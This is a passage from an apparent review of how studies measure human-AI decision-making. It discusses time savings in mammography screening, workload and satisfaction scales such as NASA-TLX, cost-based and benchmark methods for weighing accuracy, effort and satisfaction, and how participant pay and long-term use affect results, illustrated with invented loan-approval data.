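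Practice may also have mattered in MASAI. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported 20% more cancers with AI support after about 80,000 women, compared with 29% more in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to work with the AI, although chance could also explain the difference. The reduction in readings stayed at 44%, but this figure depends mostly on how the AI sorts the images, so it doesn't indicate whether the radiologists were getting faster.

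How people are paid also affects how fast they work. Suppose an online worker gets $4 for judging 40 loan applications. Finishing in 40 minutes pays $6 an hour, and finishing in 20 minutes pays $12. The worker therefore has a reason to accept the AI's advice without reading it, which a salaried loan officer may not have. Swaroop and colleagues avoided this by paying $7 for a session of fixed length, so rushing didn't let anyone leave early. They also paid a $3 bonus to the best performer in each group. A bonus for each correct answer, like the one Dreyfuss and Hoong paid their loan officers, gives people a reason to be careful, but they may still hurry if they can leave once they finish.

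### Time spent checking, and work that moves elsewhere

Most experiments record a single time for each case, from when it appears to when the person submits an answer. If the advice is shown from the start, this time includes both reading the case and checking the advice. If people answer once before seeing the advice, researchers can time the two stages separately and see how long the checking takes. They might find that an explanation saves ten seconds of thinking but takes fifteen seconds to read.

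An AI can also save one person's time by giving work to someone else. In MASAI, radiologists with AI support called back 83 more women, whom other staff had to examine. The extra work was mostly worthwhile, because screening found 76 more cancers with only seven more false alarms. A system that saved the radiologists as much time but called back hundreds more healthy women would have looked equally efficient if only readings were counted.

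The time a physician or a model takes to give a diagnosis does not include work done beforehand, such as the clinicians' case summaries and the researchers' prompt in the GPT-4 diagnosis trial.

### Counting the cases that reach a person

If the AI decides some cases by itself, researchers can measure human effort as the share of cases that go to a person. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that makes a decision when it is confident enough and otherwise asks a person. The system learns from each answer so that it can ask less often. In tests on four datasets that included driving and robotics, it needed 25% to 81% fewer human decisions than the alternatives.

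Their count includes the cases people label to train and check the system, which is fairer than counting only the cases that arrive after launch. But they assume the person is always right. Real reviewers make mistakes, and someone who sees only the AI's difficult cases may make many.

Measuring savings by the number of cases also assumes that every case takes the same time. Suppose the bank's officer, working alone, takes 80 seconds on each of the 50 easy applications and 160 on each of the 50 hard ones. If the AI takes over the easy ones, the officer handles 50% fewer cases but saves only 33% of the time, because the hard ones still take 8,000 of the original 12,000 seconds.

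The same caution applies to MASAI, where the researchers counted readings rather than minutes. Lång and colleagues say the total includes readings at consensus meetings, so a glance at a clear image counts as much as a second look at a doubtful one. With AI support, difficult images make up a larger share of the remaining readings, so the average reading may well take longer. But it would have to take about 80% longer to cancel out the saving, which seems unlikely given how little AI support changed reading times in the earlier experiment.

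## How does AI advice change the experience of the person who decides?

A count of readings or minutes measures how much work an AI removes, but not what the remaining work is like. A radiologist who reads half as many mammograms may find the job more interesting because the dull images are gone, or more tiring because the ones left are difficult.

In experiments, the effect of AI advice on people's experience depends on what the AI leaves for them to do. People were more satisfied when they could adjust a model's forecasts than when they had to accept them. They were also more satisfied when an AI passed them the cases they were good at. When an AI left them only one option, they felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful. Most of this evidence comes from members of the public in short online sessions, and very little comes from professionals at work.

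### What researchers ask about

Task satisfaction covers several feelings, and one can rise while another falls, so researchers ask about them separately. Most of the examples in the table come from three papers: *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016; in print 2018), *Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) and *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024).

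| Part of the experience | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the process | Rate the process you used, from very dissatisfied to very satisfied | Dietvorst and colleagues |
| Confidence in the process | Rate your confidence that the process performed well | Dietvorst and colleagues |
| Competence | "I am confident about my ability to do the task." | Hemmer and colleagues |
| Autonomy | "I can make decisions about how to prevent crashes independently." | Faas and colleagues |
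| Meaningfulness | "The work I do is meaningful." | Faas and colleagues |
| Motivation | "I have fun performing the task." | Faas and colleagues |
| Mental demand | "The task was mentally demanding." | Faas and colleagues |
| Frustration | Rate how irritated, stressed or discouraged you felt | NASA-TLX (explained below) |

Autonomy and competence are concepts from self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation. It holds that people need to choose their own actions, do things well and feel connected to others.

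Participants don't always distinguish between these feelings. Faas and colleagues also asked whether people felt fulfilled by the task, but the answers correlated at 0.87 with the answers about fun, so the team reported only one of the two.

All these questions are about the work. A person can answer them very differently from questions about the tool, as in this invented example of a loan officer before and after her bank introduces an AI.

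| Statement, rated from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), invented data | Before the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is easy to use | Not applicable | 6 |
| The AI's advice is useful | Not applicable | 6 |
| My work is mentally demanding | 5 | 3 |
| I make my own decisions | 6 | 3 |
| My work is meaningful | 6 | 4 |

The officer likes the tool and finds the work easier, but she has lost much of what she valued about the job. A questionnaire about the tool or her workload would not detect that loss.

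### Measuring workload with NASA-TLX

The best-known workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate it on six scales from 0 to 100:

- Mental demand: how much thinking, remembering and deciding the task required.
- Physical demand: how much physical activity it required.
- Temporal demand: how rushed the pace felt.
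- Performance: how well people think they did, from perfect (0) to failure (100).
- Effort: how hard they had to work to do that well.
- Frustration: how irritated, stressed, insecure or discouraged they felt.

The raw score is the plain average:

raw score = sum of the six ratings / 6

The weighted score accounts for what made the task hard for each person. The six scales form 15 pairs, and for each pair the person picks the scale that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5, so the weights add up to 15.

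weighted score = sum of (weight × rating) / 15

Here is how the loan officer might fill it in.

| Scale (invented data) | Weight | Rating without AI | Rating with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 70 | 40 |
| Temporal demand | 4 | 60 | 60 |
| Effort | 3 | 60 | 50 |
| Frustration | 2 | 40 | 80 |
| Performance | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Raw score | | 45 | 45 |
| Weighted score | | 59 | 52 |

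Going by the raw score, the AI seems to have changed nothing, while going by the weighted score, it seems to have made the work easier. The officer's frustration doubled, but this isn't visible in either score, so researchers should report the six ratings as well as the total. The total also mixes two kinds of outcome, because people use the performance scale to rate how well they think they decided.

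NASA-TLX has no questions about autonomy, enjoyment or meaning, so researchers have to ask about those separately. Someone who spends the day accepting AI recommendations may report very little workload but be very bored.

### A little control over the forecasts

Dietvorst and colleagues had 818 online workers predict how high school students had ranked on a maths test. The workers saw nine facts about each student and a statistical model's forecast. They knew the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentile points on average. Half of the workers had to use the forecasts unchanged, a quarter could move each one by up to 10 points, and the rest could change them as much as they liked.

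After making ten forecasts, but before learning how accurate they were, the workers rated their satisfaction with the process. Both groups that could make changes were more satisfied than the group that couldn't. Going by the reported test statistics, the difference was about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. The 10-point limit didn't seem to bother people, since those who had it were about as satisfied as those who could make any change. Confidence in the process did not differ significantly between the groups.

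Lack of control may not fully explain why workers who couldn't change the forecasts were less satisfied. They made no forecasts of their own and only looked at the model's, so they may also have been less satisfied because they had nothing to do.

Workers who were free to depart from the model's forecasts were more satisfied than those who had to accept them, but they also made significantly larger errors. Satisfaction and accuracy also conflict in designs that reduce overreliance but that people dislike. However, the workers with the 10-point limit were just as satisfied as those with no limit, and their errors were not significantly larger than those of workers who had to accept the forecasts. Researchers need to measure both satisfaction and error to find an arrangement like this one.

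### Getting the cases that suit you

An AI can also affect people's experience by choosing which cases they see. Hemmer and colleagues tested this in an experiment where the AI labelled some photos itself and passed the rest to people. This appears to be the image experiment from the 2024 meta-analysis.

Each of 196 people labelled 20 distorted photos of things such as bears and boats. One group knew that the AI had passed the photos on to them. Another group got photos from the same selection but didn't know the AI had passed them on, and a third got random photos.

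| Group | Correct labels | Task satisfaction, out of 5 | Confidence in own ability, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos from the AI, people knew | 84.5% | 3.65 | 5.29 |
| Photos from the AI, people didn't know | 83.7% | 3.62 | 5.37 |
| Random photos | 67.1% | 3.35 | 4.63 |

The meta-analysis recorded the person and AI together as 84% accurate, but that figure matches people's accuracy on only the photos they labelled. If we include the photos the AI kept, the team was 80% accurate, which is still better than the AI or people alone.

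Knowing about the AI made no significant difference to satisfaction, so the gain came from the photos themselves. It isn't clear how much of the gain was enjoyment, because the satisfaction score averages three questions and only one is about enjoying the task. The other two are about people's satisfaction with their performance and with how much they had learned. People who were doing better had good reason to be more satisfied with their performance.

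Hemmer and colleagues argue that people were more satisfied because they felt more capable. When they accounted for people's confidence in their own ability, the estimated effect on satisfaction fell from 0.34 points to 0.05 for the group that knew about the AI. But participants answered both sets of questions at the end, so being satisfied could also have made them feel more capable.

Ratings like these are noisy. Within each group, satisfaction had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, more than twice the 0.34-point difference between the groups. Researchers can deal with this kind of noise by recruiting enough people, because averages vary much less than individual ratings. With about 65 people in each group, the estimated difference had a standard error of only 0.12.

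The opposite might happen at the bank from the earlier examples. If its AI handles the easy applications and sends the officer only those that are hard for everyone, she may feel less capable.

### One option or several

Faas and colleagues had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone. Participants watched ten 40-second videos, each ending in an emergency such as a low battery or strong wind, and then had up to seven seconds to choose what the drone should do. The screen always showed six actions, but the AI could block the ones it advised against. Depending on the group, this left one, two, four or six to choose from. The right action was available in each of the first nine emergencies.

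People with one option were the most accurate, since that option was right. They also decided fastest and reported a lower workload than people with four or six options did. But they felt less autonomous than every other group and found the work less meaningful than people with two or six options did.

The table shows the ratings that the team's statistical model implies after the first and ninth decisions, on scales from 1 to 7.

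| Rating | One option, first to ninth decision | Six options, first to ninth decision |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 4.31 to 4.17 | 4.76 to 5.05 |
| Meaningfulness | 4.96 to 4.72 | 5.27 to 5.43 |
| Motivation (fun) | 5.04 to 4.94 | 5.14 to 5.14 |
| Workload | 3.29 to 3.10 | 3.57 to 3.50 |

A study that measured only accuracy, time and workload would have favoured the single option on all three. In practice the case for the single option would be weaker, because real AI systems make mistakes that a person given only one option can't correct.

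Faas and colleagues also describe a similar trade-off in an experiment by De Vreede and colleagues. People who could always see the AI's advice made better decisions but felt less autonomous than people who chose when to reveal it.

People can feel that they have a choice even when they have very little. In the drone experiment, the main difference was between having one option and having more than one. In another of Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, 71% of people agreed to use the model when they could move its forecasts by up to 10 points, and 68% agreed when the limit was 2 points. Faas and colleagues warn that a designer could exploit this by offering choices that make no practical difference. A high autonomy rating therefore doesn't prove that someone has real influence over the decision.

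The drone experiment also helps answer the objection that a crowdworker's rating after an hour is weak evidence about a job. Between the first and ninth decisions, the gap between the two groups in the table grew from 0.45 to 0.88 points for autonomy and from 0.31 to 0.71 for meaningfulness. If the gaps kept growing, short experiments would underestimate the effect. But people might also get used to having only one option, and nine decisions are too few to show what happens over a year.

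### Professionals at work

Professionals could tell us more about real jobs, but researchers have rarely measured their experience in experiments. Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield (2024) therefore could not say, in *Effectiveness of AI-based decision support systems in work environment*, how AI advice affects experts' psychological load, such as mental effort. Some samples in their review were also tiny, with 12 physicians in one study of workload and five therapists in another.

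Buschmeyer and colleagues reviewed only controlled experiments and left out individual comments about workload because such comments are hard to compare. Interviews with professionals may therefore contain evidence that the review doesn't cover.

Some newer evidence comes from research on writing with AI rather than making decisions with it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) describes research in which people who published text ghostwritten by an AI felt less ownership of it. This suggests that handing over a task can take away some of its value even when the result is good. A loan officer might feel the same about decisions that are no longer really hers, but people may care more about authorship when they write.

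In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), people produced a piece of work with an AI in a single session. Those who were more comfortable delegating to AI beforehand finished more confident in the result (a correlation of 0.68), more engaged (0.62) and more satisfied with their use of the AI (0.53). Their work was no more complete or valid than other people's. The reported p-values imply only about 20 participants, so the exact correlations are uncertain.

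This is another reason not to treat satisfaction as evidence of quality. The participants may still have been right about being satisfied, because people can judge their own work poorly and know whether they enjoyed doing it.

Burnout, loss of motivation and loss of skill can take months to develop. Neither the online experiments nor these sessions lasted long enough to detect them.

### Does a bad experience lead to bad decisions?

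Experience is worth counting as an outcome for two reasons. One is practical, since people who dislike the work may avoid the tool, leave the job or decide less carefully. The other is that the experience matters to the person doing the work, whether or not it affects the decisions.

The practical reason has the most support on whether people use the tool. In their first experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues let people choose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or on the model's. Only 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 points. People who couldn't make changes also had larger errors, because more of them relied on their own, weaker forecasts.

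These people chose before they had tried the task, so the result shows that they wanted control, not that a bad experience had put them off. The experiment with 818 workers comes closer to testing the effect of experience, because the workers chose a method for ten more forecasts after finishing the first ten. Of those who had been able to change the model's forecasts, 30% chose to accept them unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not.

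Greater satisfaction may explain this. Another possible explanation is that the workers who couldn't make changes hadn't made any forecasts of their own, so they hadn't found out how inaccurate these would be. The groups' accuracy in the second round depended mainly on how much adjustment was allowed in that round. People who chose to adjust within the 10-point limit were wrong by 17.9 points on average, compared with 20.3 for those who chose to adjust freely and 24.5 for those who used only their own judgement.

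People may also undermine a system that takes their decisions away. Faas and colleagues describe a case study by Strich and colleagues in which loan officers' main task was to enter information into an AI system and tell applicants its decision. The officers started manipulating the information to influence the results. This could leave a bank with worse decisions and unreliable data, even if its AI had been accurate in tests.

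There is less evidence about staff turnover. Hemmer and colleagues cite older research on organizations that links job satisfaction to turnover, commitment and productivity. The link may well hold for people who work with AI advice, but we can't use a difference of 0.3 points after ten minutes of labelling photos to predict who would resign.

The evidence on the quality of later decisions is also weak. Among people in the drone experiment who had at least two options, accuracy was about five percentage points higher for each extra point of autonomy. But participants found out after every decision whether they had saved the drone, so success may have made them feel more autonomous. For each extra point of motivation, people took about a tenth of a second longer to decide and were not significantly more accurate.

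If the practical reason were the only one, researchers could often skip the questionnaires and just record how often people use the tool, how many resign and how accurate their decisions are. A questionnaire might still give an earlier warning.

### The worker's experience as a value in itself

The second reason is that people spend much of their lives at work, so an AI that makes the work duller leaves them worse off even if their decisions are as good as before. This reason doesn't depend on any of the links above.

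In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) tested how much accuracy people would give up for a worker's enjoyment. They asked 800 participants to act as managers and assign projects to a person or an AI. The participants knew how accurate each was likely to be, and how much the person would enjoy the project compared with their other work.

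For the first 200 participants, who weren't told how important the projects were, about 3.5 points of enjoyment offset one point of accuracy. At that rate, if a loan officer is 75% accurate and the AI is 85% accurate, these participants would favour giving her the work only if she enjoyed it about 35 points more than the alternative, out of a maximum of 100. They gave enjoyment more weight when the person would dislike the project.

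The other 600 participants also knew what was at stake.

| Stakes | Enjoyment needed to offset one point of accuracy | Enjoyment needed to offset a ten-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.96 | About 30 |
| Medium | 4.03 | About 40 |
| High | 6.11 | About 61 |

Participants were therefore willing to give up some accuracy for a worker's enjoyment even when the stakes were high. Their choices don't show whether they valued enjoyment for its own sake or expected happier workers to be more useful. They also didn't have to bear the consequences of mistakes, and a real manager who did might give up less accuracy.

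The balance could also change if a company lets a language model assign the work. Collins and colleagues gave the same choices to 21 models. For high-stakes projects, 11 of them made choices implying that the more accurate worker should get the project whenever accuracy and enjoyment conflicted.

When a judge uses AI advice to decide whether a defendant stays in jail, the accuracy of the ruling should count for much more than the judge's experience, and the defendant could fairly object if it didn't. The judge's experience can still matter when two ways of presenting the advice lead to equally good rulings. The court can then choose the one that makes the judge's work more fulfilling.

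## Which outcomes should a study measure, and how should it weigh them?

Researchers have to decide which outcomes to measure and what to do when those outcomes conflict. A court can choose easily between two displays that lead to equally good rulings, but in most choices one option leads to better decisions while another is faster or more pleasant to use.

### Matching the measures to the question

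Lai and colleagues advise researchers to choose measures that fit their question. A team that wants to know whether a display saves radiologists time has to time them, and should also check their accuracy in case they are saving time by reading carelessly.

Accuracy is a suitable measure only for decisions that have a right answer, such as judging whether a borrower will repay a loan, and not for matters of taste, such as choosing a song. Researchers can turn a matter of taste into a factual question, such as which film will earn the most at the box office, but then they are studying forecasts. To study the choice itself, they can still measure how long it took and how satisfied the person was.

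The source of the right answer also matters. Lai and colleagues distinguish tasks where outside events determine the answer, such as predicting whether a defendant will be rearrested, from tasks where human judgement determines it, such as deciding whether a photo shows a train. People are already good at recognizing trains, so AI advice that makes crowdworkers more accurate at it may only be correcting lapses of attention. That gain may not carry over to bail decisions.

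Lai and colleagues also found that researchers often write their own survey questions and don't publish them, which makes studies hard to compare. They recommend using existing, validated scales and working towards common measures. Reliance is also hard to compare across studies. Raees and Papangelis found three views of what counts as appropriate reliance in just 22 studies.

Any set of standard measures reflects a judgement about what matters, and Lai and colleagues ask researchers to keep questioning that judgement. If every paper on loan advice reports accuracy and none reports what loan officers think of the work, developers will have little published evidence for choosing a design that officers like.

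Vaccaro and colleagues encourage researchers to report completion time, financial cost and the practical consequences of different errors. They also point out that accuracy is usually harder to improve near the top of the scale. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while going from 60% to 61% removes one error in 40.

### Reporting each outcome separately

The simplest way to handle several outcomes is to report each one and let readers weigh them. A bank with too few loan officers and a bank with too many bad loans can then weigh the same results differently.

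Outcomes don't need to be weighed when one option is better than another on all of them. In the invented bank example, Team A (advice at once) is more accurate, faster and more satisfied than the officer alone, so the bank can rule out the officer alone. It still has to weigh the outcomes to choose between Team A and Team B (officer decides first), because Team B is more accurate than Team A but slower and less satisfied.

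Reporting results separately can also help explain an improvement. A new display may raise accuracy by leading people to accept more of the AI's advice, without making them better at spotting its mistakes. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should look at accuracy and reliance together.

Researchers who measure several outcomes can emphasize whichever result looks best. If they test ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level and the AI affects none of them, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one significant result. Naming the main outcome in advance reduces this problem.

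### Setting a floor

A study can also require a minimum level on one outcome and look for improvement on another. Medical researchers do this in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a cheaper or easier treatment is at most slightly worse than the usual one. Researchers in the Swedish screening trial took this approach when they set a limit on the increase in cancers between screenings and also counted the readings saved. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly suggest specifying acceptable quality thresholds for the person, the AI and the team.

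A floor works well when nobody should trade away a standard, such as a legal or safety requirement. With a floor, researchers also don't have to decide how many seconds a correct decision is worth.

But the choice of floor can determine the result. If the bank requires 80 correct decisions out of 100, both teams qualify and Team A wins on speed and satisfaction. If it requires 83, only Team B qualifies. The bank should therefore set the floor before it sees the results. Accuracy above the floor also doesn't count, so a team with 95 correct decisions would be treated the same as one with 80.

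Showing that a team meets the floor can take a lot of data. If Team A gets 82 of 100 applications right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 90%, so its true accuracy could easily be below 80%. The bank would need about 1,400 applications at the same success rate to be confident that the team's true accuracy was above 80%. Finding no significant difference between two arrangements doesn't show that they perform equally well, because a small study can miss a real loss.

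### Combining the outcomes in one score

Managers often want a single usability score. *A Method to Standardize Usability Metrics Into a Single Score* (Sauro and Kindlund, 2005) builds one from tests of financial and accounting software, in which 129 people made 1,860 task attempts. For each attempt, the researchers recorded whether the person completed the task, how many errors they made, how long they took and how satisfied they were.

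They found that a single statistical component could account for 56% of the variation in the four measures, and that all four contributed about equally to it. They therefore gave each one the same weight:

usability score = 0.25 × (completion + errors + time + satisfaction)

Because the four measures have different units, Sauro and Kindlund first put them on a common scale where higher is better. For time and satisfaction, they divided the distance between the average result and a limit for acceptable performance by the standard deviation. For completion and errors, they converted the failure rate to a position on a bell curve, so that a completion rate of 80% became 0.84.

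A score like this is convenient for tracking a product or comparing versions of it. But the equal weights are based on how the measures vary together, not on how much each one matters. A hospital can't use a correlation between speed and accuracy to decide how many minutes of a radiologist's time it should spend to avoid missing a tumour. Weighting the four measures equally also gives efficacy half the total weight, because completion and errors both concern efficacy, while efficiency and satisfaction get a quarter each.

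The bank example shows how much can depend on the method. A common way to standardize results is to subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation. The table does this for the three arrangements that involve an officer, and reverses the sign for time so that faster arrangements score higher.

| Arrangement (invented data) | Accuracy | Speed | Satisfaction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
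| Officer alone | −1.38 | −0.27 | 0.00 | −0.55 |
| Team A | 0.43 | 1.34 | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| Team B | 0.95 | −1.07 | −1.22 | −0.45 |

Team A wins easily with equal weights. If speed and satisfaction share the remaining weight equally, Team B wins only when accuracy gets more than 82% of the total. But if the bank drops the officer working alone from the comparison and standardizes again, Team B wins when accuracy gets only a little more than 50%. This shift is a serious flaw in the method, because neither team's results have changed. The fixed limits that Sauro and Kindlund use reduce the problem, because they don't depend on which arrangements are in the study.

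A published score should therefore come with its components and weights, so that readers can try other weights.

### Counting the cost of errors and time

If the bank knows what errors and time cost, it can express both in dollars:

expected cost = errors × cost per error + minutes × cost per minute

Suppose an officer's time costs $1 a minute. The table leaves out the price of the AI, which is the same for every arrangement that uses it.

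| Arrangement (invented data, 100 applications) | Errors | Cost of time | Total at $20 an error | Total at $100 an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 25 | $200 | $700 | $2,700 |
| AI alone | 15 | $0 | $300 | $1,500 |
| Team A | 18 | $100 | $460 | $1,900 |
| Team B | 16 | $250 | $570 | $1,850 |

The AI alone is cheapest at either price, because it makes the fewest errors and takes no officer time. If the bank needs an officer to make the final decision, Team B is the cheaper team only when an error costs more than $75, because it spends $150 more on time to avoid two errors.

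These weights have a practical meaning, so readers can dispute them. A loan manager can probably estimate what a bad loan costs, even if she doesn't know whether accuracy deserves 50% or 82% of a usability score.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, used the same idea to decide how to train an AI. In their model, a person either accepts the AI's answer at no cost or ignores it and solves the case alone. A correct decision earns 1, a wrong one loses β, and solving the case costs λ in effort. If the person is right with probability a and the AI with probability h, the expected payoffs are:

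accept: h − (1 − h)β

solve: a − (1 − a)β − λ

Accepting is at least as good when:

h ≥ a − λ / (1 + β)

The last term is the cost of solving the case divided by the difference in value between a right and a wrong decision. When the officer at the bank works alone, she is right 75% of the time, spends $2 worth of time on each application and loses $100 by being wrong. She should therefore accept any recommendation that is at least 73% likely to be right (0.75 − 2/100 = 0.73).

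In this model of human-AI teamwork, the AI's accuracy matters only on the cases where the person accepts its answer. Bansal and colleagues therefore compared AI models trained to maximize the team's expected payoff with models trained in the usual way for accuracy. In one test, the models predicted which hospital patients would die. When the simpler type of model was trained for team payoff, its accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points (from 88.1%), but the expected team payoff rose from 0.694 to 0.760.

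On a set of credit applications, the usual training produced a model that was 73% accurate but gave the team an expected payoff of 0.487, less than the 0.5 a person would have earned by ignoring it. A model trained to maximize the team's payoff had low confidence in its prediction for every application, which left all the decisions to the person.

This is weak evidence about real teams, because all the users were simulated. They always made the rational choice, and in these tests they made no mistakes when they solved a case themselves. The expected payoff also depended on the model's own confidence scores. When Bansal and colleagues scored the decisions only as right or wrong, the new training lowered the payoff in nine of 12 comparisons. Their results support counting effort as well as accuracy, but they don't show that people would make better decisions with the retrained models.

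### Rare errors with very high costs

So far, we have treated all errors as equally serious. But Vaccaro and colleagues noted that in radiology or bail decisions, for example, it may be worth including a person just to prevent a few extremely serious errors.

Suppose two of the AI's 15 errors and one of Team A's 18 cost the bank $5,000 each, while the rest still cost $100.

| Arrangement (invented data) | Ordinary errors | Severe errors | Officer time | Total |
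|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 13 × $100 | 2 × $5,000 | $0 | $11,300 |
| Team A | 17 × $100 | 1 × $5,000 | $100 | $6,800 |

Team A makes three more errors than the AI but costs $4,500 less. It is cheaper whenever a severe error costs more than $500. A study that reported only accuracy would have favoured the AI.

But the comparison now depends on one severe error, which could easily be due to chance. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between severe error rates of 2% and 1%, the bank would need about 2,300 applications for each arrangement, if each arrangement handled different applications. Researchers could instead test a sample with extra high-risk cases and then adjust for how often those cases occur in practice. But people may be more alert when such cases are common, so this could make a team look safer than it would be at work.

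### Satisfaction has no agreed price

A bank can look up or estimate what an error or a minute of work costs, but it can't do the same for a point on a satisfaction questionnaire. At $100 an error, Team B costs $50 less than Team A for every 100 applications, but its officers rate their satisfaction a point lower. The bank has to decide whether an extra point of satisfaction over those 100 applications, about four hours of work for Team B, is worth more than $50.

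Researchers could ask officers how much pay they would give up for the more satisfying arrangement. The officers' answers would partly depend on how much they earn, and they might not know how they would feel about the job after a year. The rate at which people trade accuracy for enjoyment can also vary with the stakes. In Collins and colleagues' experiment, managers required more enjoyment to offset a lost point of accuracy when the stakes were higher.

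Leaving satisfaction out of the calculation still sets a price on it, which is zero. It is better to report costs and satisfaction scores side by side and state the price at which the choice changes, which here is $50 a point. Readers can then see how much they would have to value satisfaction to choose either team. If an error costs $75, the two teams cost the same, so satisfaction alone favours Team A.

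### How well could the team have done?

These methods compare arrangements with one another but don't measure how much a team could improve. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares the team with an ideal decision-maker who can choose between the person's answer and the AI's in every case.

They define the rational baseline as the better result from either always following the person or always following the AI. The rational benchmark is the result an ideal decision-maker would achieve by looking at each case and both answers, and knowing how reliable each answer is for that type of case. The ideal decision-maker still makes mistakes, because the available information doesn't settle every case.

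Suppose the officer's first answers in Team B compare with the AI's as follows.

| Applications (invented data) | Number | AI right | Officer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer and AI agree | 70 | 65 | 65 |
| They disagree, applicant has a regular income | 18 | 16 | 2 |
| They disagree, applicant has an irregular income | 12 | 4 | 8 |

The baseline is the AI's 85 correct decisions. The ideal decision-maker would follow the AI on regular incomes and the officer on irregular ones, which gives a benchmark of 65 + 16 + 8 = 89. A team could therefore gain at most four correct decisions over the AI alone. Team B got 84 right, five fewer than the benchmark.

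Guo and colleagues split a shortfall like this into two parts. Suppose the officer followed the AI in 21 of the 30 disagreements, whereas the ideal decision-maker would have followed it in 18. If the ideal decision-maker also had to follow the AI 21 times, they would add three applications with irregular incomes and could expect 88 correct decisions. So the officer lost one correct decision by following the AI too often (reliance loss) and the other four by following it on the wrong applications (discrimination loss). Guo and colleagues divide both by the room for gain, which gives losses of 0.25 and 1.

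Making the officer more sceptical of the AI in general could recover about one decision, but to recover the other four, she would have to learn that its advice is less reliable for irregular incomes.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions. Bansal and colleagues, who ran the experiment, had suspected that explanations failed to improve decisions because people relied too much on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

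In another experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from their answers. Researchers can learn little about the display from a failure to beat the AI in that experiment, because almost no display could have led to synergy. They could check for such a large gap in a pilot study before they recruit a full sample.

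The method requires researchers to know what each person would have answered without advice. The benchmark is also hard to estimate when every case is different. Treating the recorded outcomes as predictable from the details of each case makes the benchmark too high, while grouping similar cases can make it too low. Guo and colleagues used the high estimate and confirmed their conclusions with the low one.

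### How pay changes what people aim for

Researchers may pay participants in a way that leads them to weigh accuracy and time differently than the researchers do. Suppose an online worker gets ten cents for each correct decision and could earn $12 an hour on other tasks. Thirty extra seconds on an application cost the worker ten cents in lost earnings, so they are worth spending only if they turn a certain error into a certain success. At the bank, 30 seconds of an officer's time cost 50 cents and an error costs $100, so the extra time is worth spending if it raises the chance of a correct decision by half a percentage point.

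Like a fixed payment per task, this payment scheme gives workers a reason to rush, so a study that uses it could overstate how much time the AI saves. Many workers are probably more conscientious than this calculation assumes, but researchers shouldn't have to depend on that.

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviews 97 papers on human-AI decisions with crowdworkers. Of these, 83 mentioned a base payment, but usually gave no reason for the amount. Some didn't describe payment, and few discussed how it might have affected the results. Kaur and colleagues warn that money, rather than the imagined stakes of the decision, can become participants' main motive. They provide a template for reporting how a study paid participants and why.

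A bonus can bring participants' priorities closer to those of the real job. If approving a bad loan costs a bank four times as much as refusing a good one, the experimenter can deduct four times as much from the bonus for that mistake. Participants then have a reason to avoid the same errors as a loan officer, although the bonus won't reproduce the pressure of deciding about a real person.

### Why one session may not be enough

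Most experiments measure the effect of AI advice on people who have just started using it. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that can differ once people have used it for a while. At the bank, with different officers in each condition, the four effects might look like this.

| Officer's experience with the AI (invented data) | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Has never used it | 75 |
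| Uses it for the first time | 82 |
| Has used it for a year and still does | 79 |
| Used it for a year and has just lost it | 71 |

The immediate effect is a gain of seven decisions (82 − 75). The habituation effect is a loss of three (79 − 82), perhaps because officers have stopped checking the advice. The two add up to the global effect of having the AI all along, a gain of four (79 − 75). The skilling effect is a loss of four (71 − 75), so officers who have used the AI decide worse without it than if they had never had it.

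A one-session study would find roughly the immediate effect and overstate the lasting benefit. It couldn't detect the loss of skill. The same four comparisons would be useful for time and satisfaction, since officers may get faster with practice or bored with checking.

Wang and Baiocchi propose an experiment that can separate these effects. Some people always have the AI, some never do, and others start or stop using it at different times chosen at random. But this design gives less precise estimates for the same number of people, which matters when the participants are doctors or judges. A study that can't use this design could still compare early and late cases, although it would be harder to separate habituation from practice at the task.

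### The people the decision is about

Accuracy, officer time and officer satisfaction are all outcomes for the bank or its staff. Applicants have their own interests, and the total number of errors doesn't show who those errors harm.

Suppose 70 of the 100 applicants would repay, half of them from cities and half from rural areas.

| Errors (invented data) | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused a good borrower from a city | 3 of 35 (9%) | 4 of 35 (11%) |
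| Refused a good borrower from a rural area | 9 of 35 (26%) | 4 of 35 (11%) |
| Approved someone who defaults | 6 of 30 (20%) | 8 of 30 (27%) |
| All errors | 18 | 16 |

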